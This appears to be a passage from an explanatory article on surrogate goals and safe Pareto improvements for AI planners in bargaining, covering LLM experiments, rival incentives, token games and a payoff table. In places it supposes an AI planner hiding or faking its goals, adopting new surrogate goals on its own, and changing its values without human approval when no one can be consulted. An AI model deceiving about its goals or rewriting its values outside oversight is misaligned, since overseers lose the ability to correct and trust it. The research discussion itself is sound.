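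Fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both worked much better than the simple instructions. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects, because a question without a surrogate threat goes through unchanged. Fine-tuning and simple instructions had strong unwanted effects in some tests of some models. One of these tests used 1,216 situations in which money might burn even though nobody had made a threat.

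The separate requests keep the model from knowing, when it responds, that the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less willing to give in if it knew this.

The results are encouraging, but they cover only the target's side. No rival took part, so the experiment can't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer models may need less help. The models also needed special instructions to behave sensibly. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

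### What a rival might refuse

B will threaten the substitute only if it believes that A's planner cares about it. Once A has adopted a surrogate goal, it has a reason to keep the goal secret, because revealing it would invite threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. If B doesn't believe the announcement, it will keep threatening the port, and A will be no worse off. The danger is greater if A only pretends to care about the substitute, since B may discover this and go back to threatening the port.

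Inspecting the planner's code would help only if A kept running that code, and a three-step procedure like the one in the experiment is easy to remove. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments a rival can verify afterward. Verification afterward might be enough in a series of small disputes, but it could come too late in a nuclear crisis.

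B may also benefit from the destruction itself. Oesterheld and colleagues consider threats to do things that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. Bombing a port purely to punish A is such a threat, but destroying A's missiles isn't, because it would protect B. If B expected A to attack, it would not burn money instead of destroying the missiles. Surrogate goals can therefore make some threats meant to compel or deter less dangerous, but they do little about preemptive attacks.

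People have sometimes accepted substitutes for battle. DiGiovanni's agenda mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, a custom among Plains Indian warriors of winning honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It also warns that these examples differ from the AI case in important ways. An obvious difficulty with single combat is that the losing champion's army can still fight.

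### A planner that values something false

A government may not trust a planner that cares about something the government considers worthless. For example, the planner might waste resources preventing money from burning by accident. Baumann suggests giving the planner a goal of preventing something that almost never happens, or a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The second option would require the planner to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which he considers quite difficult.

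Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the planner may not want to keep its surrogate goal. Once it has the goal of avoiding platinum spheres, it has a reason to deflect threats away from that goal too, by adopting another surrogate. Baumann answers that designers could also make the planner value keeping its current goals, although he admits that it isn't clear how.

Some improvements don't require a false value. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's "token games", the two sides first commit to a list that translates each pair of moves into real actions and payments. Their planners then choose the moves, which have no effect by themselves. One example starts from a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede without a payment in return.

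| Planners' choices | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the planners face the same choice on a different scale and can judge it by their governments' real values. But a clash now has to be bad in reality, or the planners would bargain differently. To make a clash worth −2, the players commit to a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision; otherwise, both swerve. Two nuclear powers would hardly agree to a 42 percent chance of starting a war. Using a false value avoids the need for such a lottery, which is the best argument for accepting the risks of a false value.

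### Choices that could rule it out

One reader of DiGiovanni's agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but that they or the people in charge of them might first make choices that rule it out. This could happen in two ways.

One way to lose this improvement is to remove a rival's reason to take part. If a government has already locked in high demands because it expects a surrogate goal to make clashes harmless, its rival has good grounds to refuse. The other way is to make the improvement impossible to carry out. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misbehavior, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate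 goals when the system cannot consult a person. Governments might be reluctant to write that exception for a planner that controls weapons, because the planner would have to judge for itself whether its leaders were dead.

The center is now preparing tests for cases where an AI model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstands what a safe Pareto improvement is. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. He warns that training models to avoid hasty commitments could backfire by delaying the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require.
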